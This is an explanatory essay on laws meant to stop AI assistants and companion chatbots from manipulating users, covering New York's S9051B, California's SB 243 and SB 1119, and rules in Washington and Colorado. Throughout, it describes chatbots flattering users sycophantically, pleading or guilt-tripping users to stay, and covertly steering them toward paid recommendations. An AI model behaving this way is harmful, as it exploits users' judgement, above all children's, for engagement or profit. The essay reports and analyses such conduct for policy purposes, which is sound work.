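# Legal requirements to design AI assistants against manipulation

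## What manipulative design is and how a law can address it

AI assistants are products that use a language model to converse with users on open-ended topics. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or a character on Character.AI, also sustains a personal or emotional relationship with the user. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% turn to them for companionship or emotional support, according to survey figures in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS). Legislators in the United States and the European Union are now deciding whether to require companies to design these products not to manipulate users.

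Three invented cases show the range of conduct at issue. A user of a companion app types that she is going to bed, and the character replies that it will miss her and begs her to stay a little longer. A man describes to a general assistant his plan to put his savings into a restaurant he has not costed, and the assistant praises the plan. A woman asks which running shoes suit a bad knee, and the assistant recommends a brand whose maker pays the operator for recommendations, without mentioning the payment. (The operator is the company that makes the assistant available to users, which may differ from the developer of the model.)

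An AI companion that pleads with its user, an assistant that praises a bad plan, and a hidden advertisement raise different problems for a law. The user can see that the companion is pleading. The assistant may praise a bad plan even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The advertisement is deliberate, and the user is unlikely to notice it.

### Manipulation, persuasion, coercion and deception

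Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement. Persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh. Coercion leaves the person only one acceptable option but does not impair their judgement, so handing over a wallet at gunpoint is a sensible choice. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can talk about real recent crashes. Manipulation can also be hard to distinguish from persuasion. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking tell a smoker nothing new, yet they do not clearly count as manipulation.

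Philosophers have no settled theory that would draw these lines exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. The most influential view in writing on technology comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on this view, defining AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see.

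The hidden advertisement fits that definition perfectly, but the pleading companion fits it badly because the user reads the plea and consciously feels its pull. Guilt trips and nagging are the standard counterexamples to the hidden-influence view because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they are easy to notice. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, concludes from such cases that manipulation is "careless influence", which need not be hidden. Ordinary usage favours Klenk's view. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that the purpose may be covert even when the pressure is not. For example, a plea that looks like affection may serve the operator's interest in a longer session. A law that made hiddenness its test would therefore have to specify what must be hidden. Carroll and colleagues list several candidates, including how the system reaches its decisions,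 how its developers trained it and the fact that a system is operating at all. Few users understand the first two, so on a loose reading almost everything an assistant does is covert.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

The sharpest disagreement is over whether manipulation requires intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say it does, as does the philosopher Robert Noggle. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as depending on what the influencer means to do to the other person's attitudes. For Marcia Baron, a manipulator must intend some aim and be reckless about how to reach it, but need not intend to manipulate.

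The praised plan is a hard case for all of this, because no engineer wrote the flattering sentence or wanted the man to lose his savings. One response is to look for intent in the system itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about a machine's mind or moral status and does not excuse its designers. They also report a stricter test, modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and stood to benefit. Evidence is hard to get, because investigators have no ready record of what a language model "foresees" and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

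Dropping intent also has a drawback, because the definition then covers accidents. A system that tries a harmful, covert tactic once, at random, would count as manipulative although it shows no pattern of such behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written when the Act was still a draft, interprets "purposefully manipulative" using intent to distinguish a systematic pattern from a chance event.

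Existing law has precedents both for requiring intent and for not requiring it. Carroll and colleagues note that financial market manipulation requires intent under United States law but not under United Kingdom law. Most American statutes on deceptive trade practices also do not require intent, though courts still treat proof of it as important evidence.

A rule about design avoids part of the problem. Manipulative design is a choice in training, instructions, interface or business model that makes manipulation likely, whether or not anyone intended it. JCOTS likewise holds that design features can create risks without anyone intending them. People at a company make that choice and often document it, so a regulator can examine it without a theory of the model's intent. Someone still has to measure how likely a design makes manipulation.

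A law also cannot simply forbid all influence on users. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useful only if it changes what the pupil believes, and the pupil may well have asked for that. Someone has to judge which changes are harmful, and Carroll and colleagues expect that judgement to be politically contentious in any realistic setting.

### How manipulation enters a product

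The first source of manipulation is training. Developers train a language model on large amounts of human text, including novels and internet posts in which people manipulate one another, and the model can learn to imitate them. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score as highly as possible. This process strengthens whatever raters like. If they like hearing that they are right, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This most likely explains the praise for the plan. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) recounts a large-scale case in which OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after the system began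 to validate harmful and delusional statements.

A company can train a system on clicks or time spent as well as on ratings. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive to influence the user whenever it can raise its reward by changing her, for instance by making her more attached. The longer the period over which the company optimises, the more opportunity the system has to do this. No system can get a person addicted in a single reply, but it might over hundreds of replies.

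The operator's instructions come next. An operator normally writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and which the user does not usually see. It can give the assistant a name, a temperament and a goal, such as keeping the conversation going. The operator may be a small company that rents the model from a large developer, so the people who wrote the instructions may never have been in contact with the people who decided how to train the model.

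Memory and personalisation give an assistant knowledge of the particular user. An assistant that remembers a user's recent divorce can be more helpful, but the same information shows where the user is vulnerable. JCOTS describes systems that log large amounts of conversation, sometimes along with activity in other apps, and adapt tone and content to a user's psychological profile. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite several studies in which information about a person made AI dialogue more persuasive.

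The conversation also takes place inside an ordinary app, which may have notifications that prompt the user to return, daily streaks, points, and clothes to unlock for an avatar. The button for leaving may be fainter than the one for continuing. These features don't need a language model, and social media companies used many of them years earlier.

Advertising and other payments give the operator a reason to steer users. A commercial preference can enter the assistant's recommendations through the system prompt, the product listings the assistant searches, or further training. The user sees only the recommendation, and in one shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering.

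These routes can lead to the same words. The companion's plea might come from romantic fiction in the training text, optimisation for session length or a system prompt that specifies a clingy character. A rule that targets the output applies to the plea whatever its origin, while enforcing a rule that targets the cause requires establishing which of these produced it.

### Why a conversation differs from a fixed dark pattern

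Consumer law already deals with dark patterns, also called deceptive design, which are interface designs that deceive or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions that take much longer to cancel than to start. Designers generally create these by hand. A pre-ticked box appears for every visitor, so an inspector can photograph it.

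A generated conversation has no such fixed element, because the model composes each reply based on what the user has said and what the system remembers about her. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that manipulative turns are mixed in with helpful ones, so the user cannot tell in advance which replies deserve suspicion. Even the developer does not know exactly what the model will write. A single transcript, whether or not it shows manipulation, therefore proves less than a photograph of a pre-ticked box. The natural evidence is how often the companion pleads across many conversations with many kinds of user.

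Someone is still responsible for the output, even though it is unpredictable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group that JCOTS quotes, attributes what users see to choices about training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and safety guardrails, as well as interface design, and concludes that chatbot outputs "are not incidental".

### Four legal tools

A feature ban forbids listed features or kinds of output. The clearest example is New York's S9051B, which prohibits flattery and emotional appeals, among other things, when a companion talks with someone under 18. Such a rule would explicitly prohibit the pleading companion's plea, and a regulator would only have to show that the product generated it.

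A process duty leaves the design to the company but requires it to assess risks, take reasonable measures and document them. The operator of the companion would have to find out how often it pleads and whether this hurts anyone, and would violate the duty just by failing to investigate. The operator would then have to respond proportionately to what it found.

A general ban forbids manipulation in broad terms and leaves regulators and courts to decide what counts. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, may add to it. A court would then have to decide whether a plea at bedtime is manipulation, and it would face the same disputes about hiddenness and intent.

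Liability after harm needs no new statute about design, because injured people, or a state on their behalf, can sue under existing law. By March 2026, 13 such cases had been brought over chatbots, most by parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). A court would consider the plea as part of how an injury happened, and probably wouldn't examine a plea that injured nobody.

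Legislators often combine these tools. Several state laws require "reasonable measures", the language of a process duty, against a list of named features.

### From the first companion laws to December 2026

New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots in May 2025, through its budget, as Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails* reported. The statute, archived as AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. The statute excludes customer service bots and tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. They must also tell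 users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The duties took effect in November 2025.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), followed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across interactions, and exempts customer service bots, productivity tools, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person would be misled, and they may not run it without a published protocol on suicide and self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must also provide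 a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Operators must report to the state annually from July 2027. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 creates a private right of action, which lets injured individuals sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the bill, analysed that April in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. It would also have required regular third-party audits. The final text includes none of these requirements. As a result, neither of these first laws covers any of the three test cases, and a companion that reminds users every three hours that it is software may still plead with them to stay whenever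 they say goodbye.

The next round of bills addressed manipulation directly. By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, many with limits on engagement optimisation or on features that foster dependency. By JCOTS's count, sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, use a narrower count of twelve companion laws. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were in force by September, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

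In September 2026 California added a law requiring risk assessments and independent audits for child safety. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. On 28 October New York's governor signed S9051B (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027.

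## The case for banning named features

The backers of New York's S9051B believe some chatbot features exist to make children attached to the chatbot, and that the law should make companies remove them. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the office of state Attorney General Letitia James and with Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly.

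Common Sense Media argues in *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet for legislators, that chatbots simulate intimacy by mirroring a child's emotions, constantly validating her and being available at any hour. She grows attached unnaturally fast, and the attachment can displace real relationships. On this view, such features do nothing to help her. An assistant can explain photosynthesis without claiming to have been lonely, so removing the claim would not hinder her learning.

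The group applies the same reasoning to general assistants. According to the fact sheet, a child who starts with homework and drifts to personal topics is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. More teenagers use general assistants than companions, so a law limited to companion apps would miss most of them. The fact sheet also reports that one teenager in three finds talking to an AI companion as satisfying as talking to friends. That suggests attachment is common, but it doesn't show which features produce it, and lawmakers need that evidence to decide which features to ban.

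Supporters also doubt that companies will remove these features unprompted. MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) reported that in December 2025 James and 41 other attorneys general asked 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, for better safeguards. Gonzalez introduced her bill the following month. At the signing in October, she said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers", according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), another campaign group, accused large technology companies of defeating or severely weakening similar bills in other states. The supporters' doubt is commercially plausible, because if pleading keeps users online for longer, a company that gives it up alone may lose them to a rival. A ban applies to every competitor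 at once. OpenAI responds that it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Gioino's *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (2026).

Engineers also know what to remove when the law lists banned features. James P. Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, praised the bill's "clear feature-based guardrails" in the New York State Senate press release announcing it, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. If a chatbot may not claim human emotions, engineers can write test conversations, count the violations and retrain the model. They would first have to work out what the law means if it only required the product to be reasonably safe.

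A feature ban is also milder than taking a product off the market. For example, a bill from State Senator Andrew Gounardes, which City & State (2026) described alongside S9051B, would halt sales of children's toys with built-in chatbots for five years.

### What S9051B prohibits

Despite its title, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to much more than companion chatbots. The signed text covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". On a plain reading, that includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. New York's 2025 law covers only companion chatbots.

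The operator may not provide the listed features to anyone in New York it knows to be under 18, or to a user whose age it has not checked by an approved method. An adult who skips the check therefore gets the restricted version too.

Exemptions cover customer service bots, tools that provide "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and systems that a business uses internally. Customer service bots and research or technical tools qualify only if the operator offers them solely for that purpose and they cannot respond on other topics. A coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up is therefore not exempt.

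The law then lists twelve categories of unsafe feature. A design feature is unsafe if it does any of these things at any point in a conversation:

| Clause | What the feature does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that the chatbot is a human or living individual or character, real or fictional, or that it has human emotions |
| (b) | States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority |
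| (c) | Presents output as the chatbot's personal opinion or as an emotional appeal, whether or not the user asked for it |
| (d) | Engages in flattery or sycophancy |
| (e) | Raises the user's emotions, unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote |
| (f) | Uses health information or personal matters that the user disclosed over twelve hours ago or in any earlier session |
| (g) | Deceives minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings |
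| (h) | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
| (i) | Endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol |
| (j) | Encourages secrecy about the conversations, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults |
| (k) | Optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails |
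| (l) | Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

Clauses (i), (j) and (l) mostly concern content that no company openly defends. The others regulate how a chatbot talks, and most of them are unconditional, so the attorney general does not have to show intent, frequent behaviour or harm to a child. A separate difficulty is how a court would treat a single borderline sentence.

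The clause on opinions applies even when the user asks for one. If a 15-year-old asks which of her two poems is better, the assistant may describe their strengths but may not present a preference as its own. The clause on emotions is more permissive. If she writes that she is miserable, the assistant may respond to that directly, but it may not open the next conversation by asking how she feels.

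The twelve-hour limit is stricter than its name suggests, because it bars the assistant from using information from any earlier session, however recent. If closing and reopening the app starts a new session, the assistant may not use something the user confided ten minutes ago. The clause restricts using sensitive health information about minors, not storing it, although Governor Kathy Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to keep it. The clause applies only to what the user disclosed, so an assistant could still use a note from a parent or a school. It also has no exception for safety, so if a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the assistant may not use that on Tuesday to treat an ambiguous message with more care. That seems a poor result for a law meant to prevent suicides, and the legislature could fix it with one sentence.

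The text sets the effective date at 1 January 2027. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) and other news reports of the signing give the same date. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post, mentions one news report that gave 1 June 2027 and notes that the governor's approval memo may have changed the date. If the date has not changed, operators have about nine weeks from the signing to comply.

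### How the bill changed before it passed

Gonzalez's January bill would have stopped chatbots from using the words "I", "my" and "me" with minors, presumably because this would make them seem less like friends. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from New York's main employers' association, objected that a shopping assistant could no longer write "I found three options for you". The first amended version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), dropped the ban. The signed law allows chatbots to use the first person but restricts what they can say with it, so a chatbot may say "I found three options" but not "I missed you".

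The flattery clause became broader. In January it applied to a chatbot that put flattery or sycophancy "over the user's safety". The signed clause drops the comparison and covers any output that engages in flattery or sycophancy. This makes a violation easier to prove, because nobody has to show that the chatbot put flattery ahead of safety, but it also covers harmless compliments. Gioino describes the clause as aimed at people-pleasing replies built to keep children engaged, but the signed wording contains no such limit. When the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, asked the governor for a veto on 1 July, its letter, CCIA (2026), still objected to the January wording.

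Legislators widened the exemptions. The first amended version exempted only internal use and customer service bots limited to direct responses. The final version dropped that limit and added an exemption for efficiency, research and technical tools. It also removed developers from the responsible parties. Another late change replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" throughout, but the definition stayed almost the same, so the law still covers more than companions.

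Two deletions weakened the law. One took away the right to sue that the January bill had given injured users. The other cut "substantial physical harm to others" from the clause on suicide and self-harm, so the list no longer directly covers a chatbot that encourages a teenager to attack a classmate.

### The three test cases under New York's list

If the user who says goodnight is 16, the companion's plea is a clear violation. It is an emotional appeal under clause (c), and "I'll miss you" also implies human emotions and a personal relationship. Legislators evidently had this conduct in mind. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep those users talking. If the user is 30 and the operator has verified her age, the companion may make the same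 plea without restriction.

The man with the restaurant plan is an adult, so the law protects him only until he proves his age. If a 17-year-old wanted to put her savings into a food stall without working out the costs, an assistant's praise for her plan would probably count as sycophancy under the signed text. Under the January wording, the attorney general would have had to argue that losing money is a safety issue.

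The clause on opinions prohibits both "I think this is a great plan" and "I think this plan will fail", since each presents a view as the assistant's own. The assistant would have to write that the plan has no figure for rent and leave the conclusion to the user. That may be good teaching, but it also means the law treats a frank warning the same as flattery when either is phrased as an opinion.

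None of the twelve categories mentions advertising or payment. An assistant could comply while recommending a sponsor's running shoes to a 14-year-old without disclosing the payment, as long as it did not phrase the recommendation as a personal opinion. The attorney general could close this gap under clause (h), which allows regulations against other features that are "deceptive as to minors". A shoe company's own bot would still be exempt if it could discuss only the company's products.

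The list therefore works best against manipulation that consists of recognisable words, and less well when the problem is a fact about the business that never appears in the conversation.

### Washington's list and a federal proposal

Washington's House Bill 2225, one of the companion chatbot laws that take effect in 2027, describes manipulative techniques by their purpose. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, meaning techniques that draw the user into an emotional relationship or prolong one. Its examples include feigned distress or guilt when a user wants to leave, and excessive praise meant to foster attachment.

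The first of these examples describes the pleading companion almost exactly. The second would cover praise for the food stall only if the praise served to build attachment, so it might not cover an assistant that flatters out of habit. Washington's approach doesn't penalize the tutor who tells a pupil she did well. It also probably wouldn't penalize an operator whose assistant made a plea despite reasonable safeguards. New York's text has no comparable allowance. But Washington's enforcers have to argue about what a technique is for and what counts as reasonable.

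In Congress, Representative Becca Balint of Vermont has proposed a ban that concentrates on the interface. Office of Rep. Balint's *Addictive Design Act*, a summary of the bill, lists these features as examples:

- typing bubbles, the moving dots that in a messaging app mean a person is writing
- avatars
- storing and using personal information from previous conversations
- requiring more engagement or payment to continue talking
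- keeping a conversation going for more than two hours
- impersonating a real person, living or dead

An inspector could check for most of these with a phone and a clock, but flattery is harder to check for. However, the bill covers such elements only when a company designed them "with the intention of" mimicking human behaviour, building an emotional relationship or keeping the user coming back. Typing bubbles that only show the system is working might therefore be lawful, and an enforcer would need the company's documents to establish its intent. The intent requirement also limits the item on memory, which is otherwise broader than New York's clause because it mentions any personal information and has no twelve-hour allowance.

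The examples do not mention a plea at bedtime, but the general definition would cover one if the company designed its companion to make such pleas. The definition does not cover unintended sycophancy. It also does not cover the hidden advertisement, unless the company meant the ad to keep the user returning.

Balint's bill also provides $3 million for research into how chatbots affect young people's mental health, and it would require companies to share data with the funded researchers. The bill would ban the features while scientists were still studying them, but supporters can reasonably reply that children are using the products now. Neither New York's list nor Washington's comes with a comparable research programme, though one would help legislators decide which items to keep.

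### The objection that the ban covers too many products

Business groups object mainly to the law's scope. The Business Council argues that New York's definition covers homework tools in schools and libraries, language-learning and accessibility apps, coding assistants, and university research tools, none of which poses the dangers of a companion. It adds that pupils from poorer families, who use such tools in place of private tutors, would lose most. Its memo cites an AI tutor that writes "I think you did a great job on that answer". Under the signed text, that sentence is an opinion and possibly flattery. CCIA makes a similar argument about special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils, and warns that minors may move to foreign companions beyond the reach of American law.

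The technology industry had used the tutoring argument before, against a youth chatbot ban in California that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to Newsday, that bill applied only to systems that simulated a humanlike relationship by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions. New York's definition has no such limit, so the argument is stronger there.

The sponsors and their allies reply that a product's label does not make it safe. In a statement issued by Common Sense Media (2026) when the bill passed, Steyer warned that a chatbot can quickly turn from a homework helper into a sexualised relationship or a "suicide coach". Bores made a similar argument in the Assembly. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the debate, reports him saying that coverage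 depends on what a product does, and that a household device could come under the law if its maker added generative conversation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that, when asked about the industry's opposition, he pointed to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family attributes his suicide to ChatGPT. That case is a reason to include general assistants, but it does not explain why a reading tutor needs the same rules.

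After the Business Council wrote its memo in May, the legislature addressed some of its objections, for example by exempting coding tools that can discuss only code. The memo's claim that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools was an exaggeration even before that change, because the law removes features and leaves the product available. A maths tutor can still mark an answer correct, explain a mistake and set a harder problem.

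Much of the objection still applies to teaching. The law has no exemption for education, and a tutor does not obviously provide "research or technical assistance". A language app's chatbot that plays a Paris waiter would be presenting itself as a fictional human, which clause (a) prohibits. A pupil who tells her reading tutor that she is dyslexic would have to repeat this at every session, unless her school had entered the information for her.

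Exempting teaching tools that cannot leave their subject would solve most of this problem. New York already applies the same condition to coding tools. The exemption would not weaken the supporters' argument about homework helpers, because they fear conversations that drift from schoolwork to the child's private life. The ban would still cover general assistants, even when a pupil uses one for homework.

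## The case for risk assessments, reasonable measures and audits

A list of banned features can only include practices that its drafters had noticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents describing how Meta trained its chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". None of New York's twelve categories mentions this practice. An app could message a 13-year-old to offer the next chapter of a story without flattering the child or claiming to have feelings, and so might not violate any item on the list.

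A process duty would still cover that message, because the operator would have to find out how unprompted messages affect children and limit them if they did harm. It would also cover features that nobody has invented yet. This matters because an operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, while New York's bill took more than nine months to go from introduction to signature.

The operator is also in the best position to detect manipulation. It holds the conversation logs, the instructions and often the training records. Before a release, it can run the same thousand test conversations on the old and new versions to see which produces more pleading messages. Outsiders mostly see the finished product. Supporters of process duties don't treat the operator's position as a reason to trust it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the companies that say they are best placed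 to identify risks also have strong incentives to increase engagement, so a law would have to make them act on what they know.

A process duty also lets operators keep a feature where it helps children and restrict it where it harms them. New York's limit on memory applies equally to a reading tutor and to a companion that brings up a lonely child's worries every night. Under that duty, an operator could keep the tutor's memory and restrict the companion's.

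### A statutory duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care, an old legal standard, on both the developers of chatbots and the companies that deploy them. The duty would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors in design, development and operation. Companies would also have to show that they had taken care by running child-safety evaluations and publishing the results. If a child were harmed anyway, a court could compare what the company did with what the duty required.

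No federal law requires a company to test a chatbot for child safety. Google and OpenAI have adopted protections voluntarily, but the group notes that the companies can quietly withdraw these protections. It also notes that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Teenagers may also move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. Lawsuits are a weak substitute for testing when the defendant runs out of money. Character.AI, which faced claims over several teenage suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

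The group's main example is ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" that same month. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group argues that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch this before release. That is plausible, since OpenAI could have tested such conversations itself. But OpenAI had already set out to build a safer version for teenagers, so it may have needed pressure to fix the failures more than help finding them. Crisis referrals are also an easier case than, for example, how warmly a companion may say goodnight, because most people agree on what a good answer looks like in a crisis.

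A duty this broad is hard to keep in force. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law centred on disclosure (Byte Back, 2026). The 2024 act concerned discrimination in important decisions about people, not chatbots.

### California's Adam's Law

California considered a similar duty for chatbots in SB 1119, which its sponsors promoted as Adam's Law (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). One version would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of listed harms to minors. The final text drops that duty (CalMatters, 2026). The bill became law on 10 September 2026, and its main requirements start on 1 July 2027.

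The approach has some industry backing. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill built on a joint ballot measure from Common Sense Media and OpenAI that included risk assessments and audits. Other child-safety groups criticised the measure and said the legislature should handle the issue, and the two partners paused their campaign.

The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it may not cover every general assistant. An operator must either determine users' ages by methods set out in other California laws or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it then has to do the following:

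1. **Assess.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must document a comprehensive assessment of the risks to children from its design, configuration and operation. An update counts as substantial if it materially changes what the product does or how well it performs.
2. **Explain the method.** The assessment must summarise the results for each type of harm, cite the public benchmarks and research consulted, and describe any other tests. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. It must also name or describe any outside child-safety experts who helped develop new tests.
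3. **Mitigate.** The operator must take and document measures that reasonably reduce every child-safety risk the assessment identified.
4. **Publish a policy.** Its website must describe, at a high level, how the chatbot prevents harm and how the operator complies with the law.

The four kinds of harm that count are physical or financial harm that the operator could reasonably foresee, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", highly offensive invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The wording on emotional harm sets a high threshold that does not apply to financial harm. A companion that upsets only unusually fragile children might not harm a "reasonable child", although those children most need protection.

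The duty to mitigate is also limited to risks that the operator identified, so an operator that assesses risks carelessly may have less to fix. A prosecutor could argue that a careless assessment is not "comprehensive", but the dispute would then be about the quality of a document. The "unreasonable risk" duty in the earlier version would have applied whether or not the operator had noticed the risk.

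The legislature partly closed this gap by adding fixed requirements. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children, whatever the assessment says. These are the ones closest to manipulation:

- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
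- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"
- encouraging the child to hide usage or get around parental controls

By default, the chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into new ones or send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. The memory rule exempts information needed for the child's safety or to support user preferences, including in education, so it avoids the problems that New York's twelve-hour limit creates for safety and teaching.

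Existing operators have until 1 January 2029 to complete their first independent audit, and must then repeat it every two years. If an operator's own assessment shows that a substantial modification increases the risk to children, the operator needs an audit before releasing it, even if none is due yet. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the law cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide. Most of their makers probably earn far less than $500 million a year, so the exemption may cover much of the market that prompted the law.

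The auditor checks whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe how the operator reduced the risks it found, how it tested those measures, who is responsible for its internal controls, and why there were any material departures from the law. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one takes effect depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, is in force by 1 January 2027. If AB 1405 is not in force by then, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the auditor may have no financial interest in the operator. The other version omits these conditions. An earlier bill would have had the attorney general write standards for auditors, but the final text relies on existing professional standards or other law.

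### How Colorado defines "reasonable measures"

Colorado's HB 26-1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing responses that simulate emotional dependence in conversations with minors, or that isolate them from real-world support. The act does not explain which measures are reasonable.

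Colorado's law also did not require the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to write rules, but his office decided that rules would make the obligations clearer, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft of 11 August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists what the department would consider, including whether the operator regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests would cover chatbots that pose as human, claim a romantic relationship with a minor, encourage secrecy or withdrawal from parents, or present themselves as the child's most important relationship. They would also cover "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress" that a chatbot uses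 to prolong a conversation.

The department would then consider whether the safeguards kept working after the tests, when the operator updated the model or added a feature. It would also consider whether the operator monitored real conversations, acted on complaints and promptly fixed the weaknesses it found. Because these are factors to weigh, an operator would not automatically break the law by skipping one test, but it could still break the law if it had a complete set of test reports and ignored them.

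The draft also interprets the Colorado act's ban on giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with intent to increase engagement. California dropped such a ban from SB 243 in 2025. Under Colorado's draft, rewards would include badges, login streaks and prizes for spinning a wheel. To judge intent, the department could consider whether such a reward lengthens sessions or brings the child back more often.

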